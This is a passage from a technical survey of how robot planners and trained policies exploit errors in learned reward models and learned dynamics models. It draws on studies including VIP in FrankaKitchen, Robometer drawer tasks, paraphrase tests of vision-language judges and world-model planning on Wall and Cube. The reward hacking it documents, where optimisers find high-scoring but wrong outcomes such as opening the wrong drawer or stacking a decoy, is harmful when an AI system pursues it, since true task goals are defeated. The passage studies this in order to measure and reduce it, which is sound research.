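The result is very different in higher dimensions. In one dimension, a sample drawn from a distribution centred on the spike lands within one width of the spike's centre with probability 0.13. With ten action coordinates, the probability of doing so in every coordinate is $0.13^{10}$, or about $10^{-9}$. At 9,000 samples per plan, even a planner already centred on the spike would hit it in only about one of 67,000 plans, so it would soon drift away. The exact objective also changes. At a temperature of $\lambda=0.1$, its value is practically zero for the ten-dimensional spike and about 0.71 for the bump, and the spike overtakes the bump only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.03.

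A gradient planner that starts on the slope of the spike climbs it in any number of dimensions, because the derivative there points to the top. But a random starting plan is also extremely unlikely to fall near a single spike in ten dimensions. Narrow errors are therefore a special danger for gradient planners only if there are so many that almost every plan has one nearby. Image classifiers seem to have that many, since an attacker can usually find a small harmful change to any picture. Reward networks may not have as many when the search can vary only a robot's actions.

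Smoothing also lowers true peaks if they are narrow. Gripping a drawer handle requires precise motion, so the plans that achieve it may occupy a region as narrow as the false spike. A planner with enough noise to miss the spike might therefore miss those plans too.

### CEM's elites and its shrinking variance

CEM gives every elite the same weight and all other samples none. Let $\gamma$ be the score of the worst elite. When CEM moves its mean to the average of the elites, it takes a gradient step on the logarithm of the probability that a sample scores at least $\gamma$:

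$$\Sigma\,\nabla_\mu\log P\big(J(\mu+\epsilon)\ge\gamma\big)=\mathbb E\big[\epsilon\mid J(\mu+\epsilon)\ge\gamma\big].$$

CEM follows from the MPPI derivation when the exponential is replaced by a function that is 1 above the threshold $\gamma$ and 0 below it. How far a score exceeds $\gamma$ makes no difference, so the height of a false peak affects CEM less than it affects MPPI at a low temperature. In the one-dimensional example with $\gamma=0.9$, a sample passes the threshold with probability 0.17 if the sampling distribution is centred on the spike and 0.87 if it is centred on the bump, so CEM favours the bump. Once $\gamma$ rises above 1, only the spike can produce elites.

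CEM's threshold rises as the search improves, while its variance falls. Suppose CEM is centred on the one-dimensional spike and draws 300 samples with standard deviation 0.3. About 47 score above 1, and the best 30 lie within 0.04 of the centre. Refitting to those 30 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.02, less than half the width of the spike. One iteration has removed the smoothing, and all later samples will land on the spike. MPPI with a fixed $\Sigma$ would keep sampling with a standard deviation of 0.3.

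Williams and colleagues observed this rapid shrinking when they built a CEM controller to compare with MPPI on their one-fifth-scale car. The narrow distribution was a problem because track conditions changed at every step, and a good plan could become catastrophic within a few steps. They tried several ways of letting the variance grow again but found none satisfactory, so they kept it constant. Implementations of CEM can therefore differ greatly in how much they smooth, even with the same number of samples and elites.

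Errors can also affect where CEM samples next, because each iteration's elite set determines the next samples. *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (2026) points out that a model can predict accurately and still be a poor guide to control, and that this mismatch can distort the elite set. A false peak that contributes a few elites in an early iteration will attract more samples in the next.

### Smoothing does not remove broad errors

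Smoothing works against spikes because they are narrow. It has no effect on an error that rises steadily in one direction. If the score is $g\cdot a$, then

$$F_\lambda(u)=g\cdot u+\frac{g^\top\Sigma\,g}{2\lambda},$$

and its slope is still exactly $g$ at any temperature and with any amount of noise. The arm's many small errors in the previous section, which added up to 0.42 over its 84 action coordinates, are of this kind.

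A gradient planner gets this direction from a single derivative. The sampling planners need more evaluations, but the number is still practical. Suppose they draw 300 samples per iteration with standard deviation 0.3, and the score varies only along this direction. CEM with 30 elites gains about 0.05 in its first iteration and the full 0.42 after about ten. MPPI gains $g^\top\Sigma g/\lambda$ per iteration, so it needs about 28 iterations at $\lambda=0.05$ and about 280 at $\lambda=0.5$. A budget of 9,000 evaluations allows 30 iterations, which is enough for CEM and for MPPI at the lower temperature. Variation in the true reward would slow both sampling planners, because they would select partly for true reward.

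Attacks on classifiers divide in the same way. An attacker with access to the network's derivative can use the fast gradient sign method, or its stronger relative *projected gradient descent*, which takes many small steps and returns to the allowed radius after each. A gradient planner performs the same kind of ascent without the radius. An attacker who can only query the classifier has to estimate the slope from its outputs. One estimator that Jordana and colleagues describe, simultaneous perturbation, changes all coordinates at once by a random $\pm\mu$ and compares two outputs:

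$$\hat g=\frac{J(a+\mu\Delta)-J(a-\mu\Delta)}{2\mu}\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta_j=\pm1.$$

Another approach averages the outputs under Gaussian noise, which is MPPI's update in the high-temperature limit. Withholding the derivative therefore makes an attack harder but not impossible.

A robot's low-dimensional action space limits the errors a planner can reach, but it also means that searching for them without derivatives takes little extra computation. A planner can estimate the full gradient by changing one coordinate at a time, which takes $n+1$ evaluations for $n$ coordinates. This is 85 evaluations for the arm, against 49,153 for a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. With 9,000 evaluations, a planner could estimate the arm's full gradient more than a hundred times.

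### GRASP and exploitable state gradients

The clearest demonstration that a planner's derivatives can lead to adversarial inputs concerns learned dynamics. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner called GRASP. Ordinary planners choose actions and let the dynamics model compute the states that follow. GRASP also optimizes the intermediate states, and penalizes any mismatch between each state and the one the model predicts from the previous state. This lets it evaluate all the time steps in parallel.

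Letting the optimizer adjust states initially caused a problem. Psenka and colleagues took three states far from the goal and moved each one slightly along the derivative of the goal distance with respect to the state. From each altered state, the model predicted that the robot would reach the goal in a single step with an action of zero. The optimizer had found a tiny change to the model's input that produced the desired output, rather than a state from which the action really leads to the goal. They compare this to adversarial attacks on image classifiers and attribute it to the high Lipschitz constants of networks with many inputs.

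GRASP therefore stops the derivative at the state input. With $f$ as the one-step model, $g$ as the goal, and a bar over a state that the optimizer must treat as a constant, it minimizes

$$\sum_t\big\|f(\bar s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\big\|^2+\gamma\sum_t\big\|f(\bar s_t,a_t)-g\big\|^2.$$

The optimizer can still improve a prediction by changing $a_t$, but not by changing the state that goes into the model. The second sum, weighted by $\gamma$, pulls every one-step prediction towards the goal, because without it the plan would stay close to where it started. GRASP also adds random noise to the states to escape poor local solutions.

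Psenka and colleagues prove that if a differentiable loss ignores the model's derivative with respect to states, its minima cannot all be plans that are consistent with the model's dynamics. GRASP, which stops this derivative, therefore pauses every 100 steps to briefly run ordinary gradient descent through the whole predicted trajectory, changing only the actions. On Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the full method succeeded in 59.0% of trials with plans of 40 steps. Letting the derivative flow through the states reduced this to 46.6%, and leaving out the ordinary gradient descent reduced it to 1.6%. The derivative was thus harmful when the optimizer could set states directly but indispensable when it could change only actions, which suggests that letting the optimizer set states is more dangerous than using derivatives.

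Psenka and colleagues state that they measure success under the learned world model, so a plan that reached the goal only through a model error would count as a success. The success rates therefore don't show whether the plans would work in the real environment. The score is a distance to the goal, with no reward network involved, so the demonstration concerns errors in the learned dynamics.

A reward network takes a state or image as input, so its derivative may well be just as easy to exploit. But GRASP's remedy does not carry over, because stopping the derivative at the reward network's input would leave a gradient planner with no information about which actions score higher. An ordinary planner already has some protection because it cannot set the image directly.

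### What hybrids show about search strength

Gradients help most when actions have many dimensions. In a toy problem from Bharadhwaj and colleagues, a planner with exact dynamics and derivatives pushes a point mass past obstacles towards a region of high reward. CEM's total reward dropped sharply as the number of action dimensions increased from 2 to 20, but the gradient planner's did not. Among several hard obstacles, the gradient planner got stuck because the slope changes abruptly at each contact. Their hybrid, which gives every CEM sample one gradient step per iteration before choosing the elites, avoided both problems.

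Psenka and colleagues found a similar pattern on Push-T, where each time step adds two action coordinates. Their results are again success rates under the learned model.

| Steps planned | Action coordinates | CEM | Gradient planner | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 40 | 80 | 61.4% | 51.0% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 100 | 30.2% | 37.6% | 43.4% |
| 80 | 160 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

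*CEM-GD* (Huang, Lale and colleagues, 2021) uses derivatives more sparingly. Its planner draws 15,000 samples for the first plan to avoid a poor local optimum. At each later step it draws only 50 and improves the best one with ten gradient steps. On four simulated control tasks, it matched or outperformed CEM with 5,000 samples per step. The gains were largest on the tasks with many coordinates (a running half-cheetah and a humanoid standing up). Trying different step sizes adds at most 80 trajectory evaluations, so the planner needed far fewer evaluations than CEM. However, it saved only about 25% of the computing time.

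These hybrids are a useful test of the adversarial view because they search harder than CEM and use the derivatives that are supposed to lead to errors. If such errors were common and severe, the reward the robot actually collects should fall. In Huang and colleagues' work, which used learned dynamics and a known reward function, that reward rose or stayed the same.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues' second experiment is more relevant here because its reward was also learned. They put their hybrid planner into PlaNet, which learns both dynamics and reward from images, and compared the rewards it collected at test time with those of PlaNet's usual CEM planner. The hybrid did significantly better on two tasks, and the difference was not significant on four others. Using derivatives through a reward network therefore caused no evident collapse, but this is weak evidence that reward networks are safe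 to search. Each comparison rests on only three training runs, and PlaNet keeps retraining on the outcomes of its own plans, which gives it a chance to correct the errors its planner finds. Bharadhwaj and colleagues name the exploitation of model errors as a main cause of poor plans and leave it to future work.

### The claim that CEM is comparatively robust

Several research groups consider sampling planners safer to use with an imperfect model. Agrawal and colleagues base this view on tests with 50 unseen trajectories in a simulated maze, where the gradient planner's dynamics gap grew during optimization while CEM had practically none. They suggest two explanations. A gradient planner moves smoothly through the space of predicted states, so it is more likely to leave the region covered by the training data and reach states where the model's errors are large. The search may also get caught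 in local minima where the predictions are wrong, because the model is not trained to have smooth derivatives.

*Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) gives similar reasons for choosing CEM to evaluate learned models. It describes CEM as robust to compounding prediction errors and better at avoiding local optima, and describes gradient planners as sensitive to model inaccuracies and unstable derivatives.

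These reasons combine two kinds of failure. Unstable derivatives can make a gradient planner stop at a plan with a low score, which is a failure to optimize. The other failure, finding an adversarial input, requires the optimization to succeed. A planner that avoids local optima better is less prone to the first failure but may be more prone to the second, because if the highest score is false, the planner that is better at finding it will make the larger error. Tian and colleagues counted how often CEM and MPPI end in adversarial plans and found that CEM is also far from completely robust.

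All of this evidence concerns dynamics models, which feed their own predictions back into themselves at every step. Small errors can therefore compound over a long plan, and the derivative has to pass through the same chain of predictions. When the dynamics are exact, the reward network's errors do not compound in this way, so CEM may have less of an advantage. Experiments with exact dynamics can measure how much of that advantage remains.

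A fair comparison would match planners by the score they reach as well as by budget. A sampling planner that finds lower scores will usually have a smaller reward gap because it has optimized the score less. If narrow errors are the main problem, gradient planners should show larger reward gaps than CEM and MPPI even at equal scores. If broad errors are the main problem, the gaps at equal scores should be similar, and CEM and MPPI should catch up with the gradient planner as their budgets grow.

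Experimenters can also add noise to the finished plan and score it again, without measuring the true reward. In the one-dimensional example, noise of 0.3 reduces the spike's average score from 2 to 0.33, but the bump's only from 1 to 0.96. A sharp drop is a reason to suspect an error but does not prove one, since a correct plan for gripping a handle may be just as sensitive. A score that stays high may still be wrong, because the network may overestimate the reward across a broad region.

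CEM's variance shrinks as it iterates, so if its reward gap comes from narrow errors, the gap should grow mainly in the late iterations, and setting a lower limit on the standard deviation should reduce it. Raising MPPI's temperature should have a similar effect on narrow errors, but against a broad error it would only slow the climb.

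## Experiments with exact dynamics, where only the reward is learned

A planner needs no learned dynamics model if it can run each candidate plan in a physics simulator, render the resulting camera image and score it with the reward network. When the robot then acts in the same simulator, the predicted outcome is the real one. A trial can therefore fail only because the search was too weak or looked too few steps ahead to find a good plan, or because the reward network's scores were misleading. The simulator also records where every object is, so experimenters can measure the true reward without relying on images.

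### VIP and the search budget

An early experiment of this kind comes from Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*. They trained an image encoder called VIP on about 72,000 clips of people doing everyday tasks, with no robot data. The user specifies a task with a goal image $g$. The reward for a step from image $o_t$ to $o_{t+1}$ is the amount by which it reduces the distance to the goal, measured between the encoder's outputs $\phi$:

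$$r_t=\|\phi(o_t)-\phi(g)\|_2-\|\phi(o_{t+1})-\phi(g)\|_2.$$

The sum of these rewards over a plan is the starting distance minus the final distance. All candidate plans start from the same image, so the planner in effect ranks them by how close their last image is to the goal image.

Ma and colleagues used MPPI as the planner in FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen where a seven-joint arm manipulates household objects. They ran 12 tasks from 3 camera views with 3 random seeds, for a total of 108 runs per setting. In the easy setting, the gripper starts near the object and the robot has 50 steps. In the hard setting, the gripper starts above the stove and the robot has 100 steps. At every step, MPPI sampled 32 sequences of 12 actions and ran them in the simulator, so one easy run required scoring 1,600 sequences. For comparison, they ran the same planner with distances from other frozen encoders,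 including R3M, trained on the same human videos with text descriptions, and a ResNet trained to classify photographs.

With this default budget, the planner solved about 30% of the tasks using VIP, and only VIP led to real progress in the hard setting. Ma and colleagues then increased the number of sequences per step. VIP's success rate rose steadily to 44%, but the success rates with R3M and ResNet, the two strongest alternatives, often fell. Ma and colleagues call this decline reward hacking in the introduction, and in the results section they attribute it to "local minima" in the distance that are unrelated to task progress and that stronger optimizers easily exploit.

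### Was the planner exploiting false optima?

If trajectory optimization acts as a search for adversarial inputs, success should fall as the search gets stronger, and a weak optimizer alone would not explain that fall. But "local minima" could mean either false optima, which a stronger search finds more often, or points where a search gets stuck, which a stronger search should escape more often.

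The planner's short horizon makes these hard to tell apart. The distance is zero at the goal image, so no outcome can score higher than the goal image. But MPPI looked only 12 steps ahead, and finishing the task often took longer than that. For example, an arm may have to back away from a handle to get around it. If every 12-step plan that does this ends further from the goal image than staying put, a strong optimizer will keep the arm where it is, while a weaker one may move it past the handle by chance. This can happen even with a sensible measure of distance, and a longer horizon would fix it.

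An uninformative reward could also produce the decline, because MPPI averages its samples. When the scores barely differ, the weights are nearly equal and the random perturbations mostly cancel out. The average of 32 perturbations has about 18% of the spread of a single one, and the average of 128 has about 9%. Using more samples would then make the robot move less, so it would open fewer doors by accident. Ma and colleagues report cumulative success, which apparently counts a run as successful if the robot succeeds at any step. This would include accidental successes, which are most likely in the easy setting, where the gripper starts near the object.

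A correct reward can also fail if it gives the optimizer too little guidance. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies with a true reward that registers only task completion. The policies solved none of the tasks, even when they received the exact simulator state instead of images.

Some other measurements do point to the learned rewards. VIP reduced both the arm's and the object's distance from their goal positions quite reliably across tasks, whereas several other encoders increased the arm's distance on average. The planner was therefore not simply copying the arm's pose from the goal image while ignoring the object. However, an arm that starts near its goal pose and moves at random would also end up further away.

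Ma and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with a carefully tuned, hand-written reward along the trajectories MPPI produced. On 8 of the 12 tasks, VIP's reward correlated strongly with the hand-written one from at least one camera view. Both VIP and R3M had local minima where the learned and hand-written rewards disagreed, and R3M's were much worse. This comparison comes close to measuring the reward gap, but it covers only the default search budget, so it doesn't show whether the gap grew with more search.

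Repeating the comparison at every budget would separate the explanations. If the planner was exploiting false optima, the learned score of the states it reached should rise with the budget while the hand-written reward falls. If the learned reward was uninformative, the hand-written reward should stay flat or fall and the arm should move less. If the horizon was too short, planning 30 steps ahead instead of 12 should restore success. Running MPPI on the hand-written reward at the same budgets would show how much of the decline comes from the planner. Looking at the highest-scoring images would also help, since giving a high score to a view blocked by the gripper is a different error from giving one to a half-open door that looks open.

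With VIP, more search against the learned reward improved the true outcome, even though the encoder had never seen a robot in training. Stronger search therefore doesn't always make a learned reward fail, at least at these budgets. Masked autoencoding (MAE), which Ma and colleagues tested on the same human videos, also improved with a larger budget, but its success rate stayed far below VIP's.

### Smoothness along recorded videos

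Ma and colleagues attribute VIP's advantage to smoothness over time. In a recording of a successful task, the distance to the final frame should fall steadily, so they counted the steps at which it rose. They also tested the encoders as inputs to policies that imitate demonstrations, which don't use the distance.

| Encoder | Steps where the distance rises, robot videos | Success in imitation | Effect of a larger MPPI budget |
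|---|---|---|---|
| VIP | 24% | 53.6% | rises to 44% |
| R3M | 32% | 55.9% | often falls |
| ResNet | 37% | 41.8% | often falls |
| CLIP | 44% | 44.3% | not tested |

R3M was slightly better than VIP for imitation, so its features contain the information a policy needs. R3M's weakness as a reward must come from the distances between those features.

The smoothness measurements fit this explanation, but they come from demonstrations by people and robots, and a planner also visits states that no demonstration contains. An encoder's distance could fall steadily along every demonstration and still be wrong when the arm blocks the camera. The count also doesn't distinguish a rise lasting one frame, which a planner with a 12-step horizon can plan past, from one lasting twenty. Some researchers have tested a small Lipschitz constant as a remedy, but that is a different property from smoothness over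 time.

### Policies trained against newer reward models

Policy training in a simulator also has a dynamics gap of zero, because the reward model scores what the robot actually did. Luo and colleagues, who ran the drawer experiment described earlier, used this to measure the reward gap in much more detail. Their main reward model, Robometer, takes an instruction and eight frames of an execution and outputs a probability of success. A second model, RoboReward-8B, rates the same frames from 1 to 5.

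Luo and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to fine-tune a diffusion policy, which generates short sequences of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. They scored 5,040 simulated executions in each training run. The robot had to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. An execution counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot didn't do this and opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. These labels came from the simulator's record of the drawers, which the reward models never received. They also ran several of the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each reward and no further training.

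| Reward used in training | Success, simulator | Wrong drawer, simulator | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Re-rendered Robometer | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

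The last row shows that wrong-drawer failures scored highly because the wrong drawer had visibly moved. After each simulated execution, Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction did not name back in its initial position, rendered the frames again and scored the new frames with Robometer. The upper drawer then appeared no further open than at the start, and the average score of the initial policy's wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19. Training on this reward left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged and raised success as much as training on true completion did. Rendering the final state a second time without resetting anything did not help. A planner that already runs its candidates in a simulator could use the same correction, but it would have to render additional frames.

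The size of the effect depends heavily on the scene. In another task, the robot had to place a red cube on a block while a decoy of nearly the same red stood nearby. Luo and colleagues predicted from the initial policy's executions which of three arrangements would lead to exploitation. Training against Robometer raised the share of executions that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and reduced it to zero in the other two.

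The restricted training with 24 noise sequences used either Robometer or LIV, which measures how well the final image matches the instruction. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings. The clearest evidence of a false maximum comes from LIV on the stacking task with a blue decoy. In one run, training on true success raised the number of successes from 20 to 63 out of 64, while the average LIV score fell. Training on LIV raised the score and cut successes to 6. The other three runs changed in the same directions. An uninformative reward would not produce this pattern, in which the optimizer found higher scores that went with worse outcomes.

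### From trained policies to planners

In one analysis, Luo and colleagues collected 20,992 executions from 41 policies in a second drawer layout and ranked them by Robometer's score. This resembles a planner's choice more closely than training does.

| Executions | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,992 | 30% | 17% | 52% |
| Top 256 | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| Top 64 | 36% | 64% | 0% |
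| Top 16 | 19% | 81% | 0% |

Taking an execution from the top 256 is roughly like taking the best of 80, and taking one from the top 16 is roughly like taking the best of 1,300. Selecting the top 256 removed all the ordinary failures and raised the success rate, but selecting the top 16 brought it below the average of the whole set. The theory predicts this rise and fall when the largest errors outrank real successes. However, the fall depends on only 16 executions, and it is absent among the 5,120 executions of the ten fully trained policies, where successes made up 44% of the top 256 and half of the top 16.

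The training results may not carry over directly to planners. The initial policy had learned from demonstrations and already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of executions, so training only had to make an existing behaviour more common. MPPI starts from random perturbations, and 32 random motions may not open any drawer, so it could miss this error or find others that a policy trained on demonstrations would never reach. A policy also has to score well on average over many starting states, while a planner fits its actions to a single one and can exploit errors that occur only from that exact view.

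PPO, like CEM and MPPI, uses the reward model's scores but not its derivative. These experiments therefore show that a search without derivatives can reach errors in recent reward models through ordinary robot motion. They do not show whether a gradient planner would find more. The direct test would be to run MPPI in the same simulator with Robometer as the score, vary the number of samples and count the wrong-drawer failures. With Ma and colleagues' default planning settings, about three episodes would require as many scores as a whole training run, which may be why such tests are rare.

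### Scores that change with the wording

Reward models can make large errors without any search. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) took recordings of real robots and changed only the wording of the instruction. They used 2,390 trajectories and 21,673 paraphrases, about nine for each trajectory. Some paraphrases replaced words with synonyms, some rearranged the sentence, and others switched between describing the action and describing the finished state. Three language models checked that the meaning had not changed.

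Each reward model rated progress from 1 to 5. A trajectory counted as contradictory if it was rated 1 or 2 under one wording and 4 or 5 under another. When the wording switched between describing the action and describing the finished state, 61% of trajectories were contradictory with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30% with GPT-5.1 and 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For RoboReward-8B, a model trained specifically to score robot trajectories, the rate was 11%. Averaging scores over several paraphrases reduced the contradictions but did not eliminate them.

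A planner cannot exploit this weakness directly, because the user sets the instruction and the planner changes only the actions. But the contradictions show that part of each score does not depend on the robot's behaviour, and picking the best-scoring plan can select for that part. Jeung and colleagues tested the consequences by using each model to select the highest-scoring of 20 recorded trajectories. The true progress score averaged 3.16 for a random choice and 4.56 for the best available trajectory. The three models compared next had nearly the same average error, about 1 point on the five-point scale.

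| Model choosing the trajectory | Contradictory trajectories | True progress of its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.1 | 30% | 3.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 3.98 |

A model's average error was therefore a poor guide to how useful it was for selection. Every model tested still chose better than chance, so selecting from 20 candidates did not make the outcome worse. Jeung and colleagues did not vary the number of candidates, so it is unclear whether progress would decline with hundreds.

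Stability under rewording does not protect a reward model against search either. RoboReward-8B was among the most stable models here, yet training against it increased wrong-drawer failures as much as training against Robometer did. Luo and colleagues rescored their drawer executions with RoboReward-8B after changing the instruction to "open the top drawer". It still rated executions that opened the middle drawer slightly higher than those that opened the top one, 4.91 against 4.83. A model whose scores depend too little on which drawer the instruction names can pass a paraphrase test for that reason.

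### Other tests that vary the budget

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, calls research on how far a policy can be optimized against a learned score "largely undeveloped" in robotics. It proposes scoring the policy at each stage of training with both the training reward model and a separate panel of models. A policy that has only learned to satisfy its own reward model should score well with that model and badly with the panel.

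A closely related experiment varies the budget but uses a hand-written score. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled between 1 and 75 short action sequences from a fixed robot policy, predicted their outcomes in a simulator and executed the best one. They introduced errors into the predictions, either by making the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly, or by adding random noise of about 10 cm to the predicted object positions. These errors create a dynamics gap, but the position noise affects the choice of sequence in much the same way as random errors in a reward network would.

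Khattar and colleagues also ran the search with a perfect score, a control that the VIP experiment lacks. With the perfect score, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the rate of safe task completion over 60 task cases from 43.8% to 49.8%. With the errors, the rate rose to 47.0% on average, and with position noise alone it rose to only 44.5%. The random position noise removed nearly all the benefit of searching but did not, on average, make the robot worse than it was without search. This agrees with the selection arithmetic for independent errors.

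Some individual tasks got worse. With position noise, the success rate for handing over a soda fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. But each figure comes from only ten episodes, and Khattar and colleagues chose this task because it showed a strong effect. They also cite a more direct result from Bakshi and Bose (2026), who found that sampling-based planning with rewards learned from human preferences reduced the true return by up to 76%. That result is evidence of a reward gap only if the planner's dynamics were exact.

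Khattar and colleagues also replaced the choice of the single best candidate with a softmax, the same weighting that MPPI uses. With 75 candidates, this raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the arm was simulated as too weak. With position noise, safe completion rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. A very soft choice lost most of the benefit of searching, and no single setting was best for both task completion and safety under every type of error.

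## Experiments with learned dynamics, where two kinds of error mix

A real robot has no exact simulator of its surroundings, so it usually predicts the outcomes of its plans with a learned dynamics model. The studies that researchers most often cite for the adversarial view also use learned dynamics, so errors in the dynamics model and errors in the reward network can both contribute to a plan's failure.

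### A known reward and a learned forward model

*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) describes planning as "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model", where the forward model is the learned dynamics. The paper assumes that the planner can compute the true reward from the observations, so $\hat R=R$. The reward gap is then zero and all the error comes from the dynamics gap, whereas in the experiments with exact dynamics it all comes from the reward gap.

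Boney and colleagues give the example of a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained a network to predict the reactor's measurements from about half a million steps of operation under a conventional controller. They ran 10,000 iterations of Adam to plan 30 hours of valve settings that would raise production by 30%. The optimized plan moved the valves abruptly, and when they executed it, the reactor departed from the model's prediction and exceeded its pressure limit. They call this a low-dimensional problem with plenty of data, but a plan of 300 time steps for three valves has 900 coordinates, so an optimizer can combine many small errors.

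Their remedy penalizes unfamiliar trajectories. A *denoising autoencoder* is a network that receives data with random noise added and learns to restore the original. They trained one on short windows $x$ of the recorded states and actions, the same recordings that had trained the dynamics model. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_n$, the best possible denoiser is

$$g(x)=x+\sigma_n^2\,\nabla_x\log p(x),$$

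where $p$ is the probability density of the noisy data. The correction $g(x)-x$ therefore points towards more common trajectories, and it is usually large when $x$ is far from the recordings. The planner maximizes the predicted reward $G$ minus the squared corrections:

$$G(a)-\alpha\sum_\tau\big\|g(x_\tau)-x_\tau\big\|^2.$$

Suppose the recordings of one variable follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the noise has standard deviation 0.5. The denoiser then moves every value a fifth of the way back to the mean. Before multiplying by $\alpha$, the penalty is 0.16 for a value of 2 and 0.64 for a value of 4. The penalty measures familiarity imperfectly, because it also drops to zero wherever the density is locally flat, for instance midway between two clusters of recordings.

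Boney and colleagues tested the penalty on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints that is rewarded for forward speed. They ran each planner for five episodes with each of three learned dynamics models, replanning at every step. Each model was an ensemble of networks trained on 300 episodes.

| Planner | Average return without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 10,955 | 12,967 |
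| Gradient planner (Adam) | failed completely | 12,796 |

Without the penalty, the gradient planner chose actions that drove the simulator into unstable states. The improvement for CEM is less certain, since it is smaller than the standard deviation of the returns, about 3,000. In shorter tests of single plans, CEM also exploited the model's errors, but less than Adam did. On Cartpole, a balancing task with one action coordinate, neither planner noticeably exploited errors, because the model was already accurate after a few episodes. These results support the idea that a planner that uses derivatives finds errors in a learned dynamics model more easily, at least when there are several joints to control.

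Replanning may even make this worse. Boney and colleagues point out that the warm start in effect gives the optimizer more iterations on every action. The warm start also carries over whatever error the last search had begun to exploit.

The penalty also discourages exploration. When Boney and colleagues used it throughout training, the robot learned to run within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten, and its performance stayed well below what the CEM planner eventually reached without the penalty.

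The autoencoder is also a network whose output the planner optimizes. Boney and colleagues recognize that a flexible network used to regularize the planner would normally have weaknesses the planner could exploit. They argue that a denoising autoencoder avoids this problem because it learns the gradient of the log-density directly. In their experiments, however, they added the squared correction to the objective and differentiated through the autoencoder. The planner was therefore minimizing a learned penalty, and its real return increased.

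A similar penalty could keep a planner close to a reward network's training data, but it would protect only against errors on unfamiliar inputs. In the drawer experiment of Luo and colleagues, for instance, a penalty from an autoencoder trained on the initial policy's executions would be low for opening the wrong drawer, because that behavior would resemble the training data.

### Executing the plan after every iteration

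Tian and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of a planner exploiting learned dynamics. They used three released world models, and the planner minimized the distance to a goal image in feature space. They ran a single search for each problem and executed the current plan from the start after every iteration. Benchmarks usually report success after an episode with replanning, which can hide bad plans.

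In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door to reach a goal in another room. CEM's success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations and fell to 0.39 after 30, although the predicted cost kept falling. With 60 iterations, the success rate fell to 0.28. Tripling the number of samples per iteration did not reduce success. The drop in success therefore depended on how long the search kept refining its plan, not just on how many plans it scored.

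For thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, they calculated how often the final plan failed on problems that the plan from at least one iteration had solved.

| World model and task | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 52% | 68% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | 14% | 32% |
| LeWM, Reacher (moving a jointed arm to a target) | 47% | not tested |
| LeWM, Cube (moving a cube with an arm) | 16% | 17% |
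| LeWM, TwoRoom (similar to Wall) | 7% | 7% |
| LeWM, PushT | 8% | not tested |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | 6% | not tested |
| DINO-WM, PushT | 0% | not tested |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | 0% | not tested |

This measure counts some failures unrelated to exploitation. If success merely fluctuated between iterations, one lucky iteration would be enough for a problem to count as solved and then lost. Fluctuation might explain the rates below 10%, but not the long decline on Wall. The table also shows that avoiding derivatives does not make sampling planners safe, since the same planner can be reliable or unreliable depending on the model and the task.

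### Where the error lies

Tian and colleagues also computed the planner's own cost for the frame the simulator actually reached. On Wall, this cost reached a minimum early in the search and then rose. The dynamics gap widened because the cost of the predicted frame fell while the cost of the real frame rose. The failure came mainly from this gap, since the feature distance was correctly high for the real outcome and a planner with exact dynamics would have rejected these plans.

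They then executed 50 candidates from one iteration to see how much of a predicted advantage was real. On average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their real costs at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20. In the selection arithmetic for normal errors, this share is constant, so more search keeps improving the outcome. Here the share fell as the search moved towards plans the model predicts less reliably.

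The high failure rate on Wall comes from an inconsistency in the released training data, where the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and predicts only half the change in position that an action causes, yet its validation loss looks normal. CEM exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the share of solved problems that CEM lost fell from 52% to 5%, and its final success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.82. Fine-tuning on the original positions had little effect, so the additional training does not explain the improvement.

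This error was broad and applied to every action, so averaging over random samples cannot remove it. It should not count as evidence that well-trained networks are full of narrow false peaks. The failures on Cube are harder to dismiss, because Tian and colleagues report no such fault in its data. Only 3% of the planned actions on Cube lay outside the range of the training data, and restricting all actions to that range left the failure rate at 16%.

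### Why failed plans look normal

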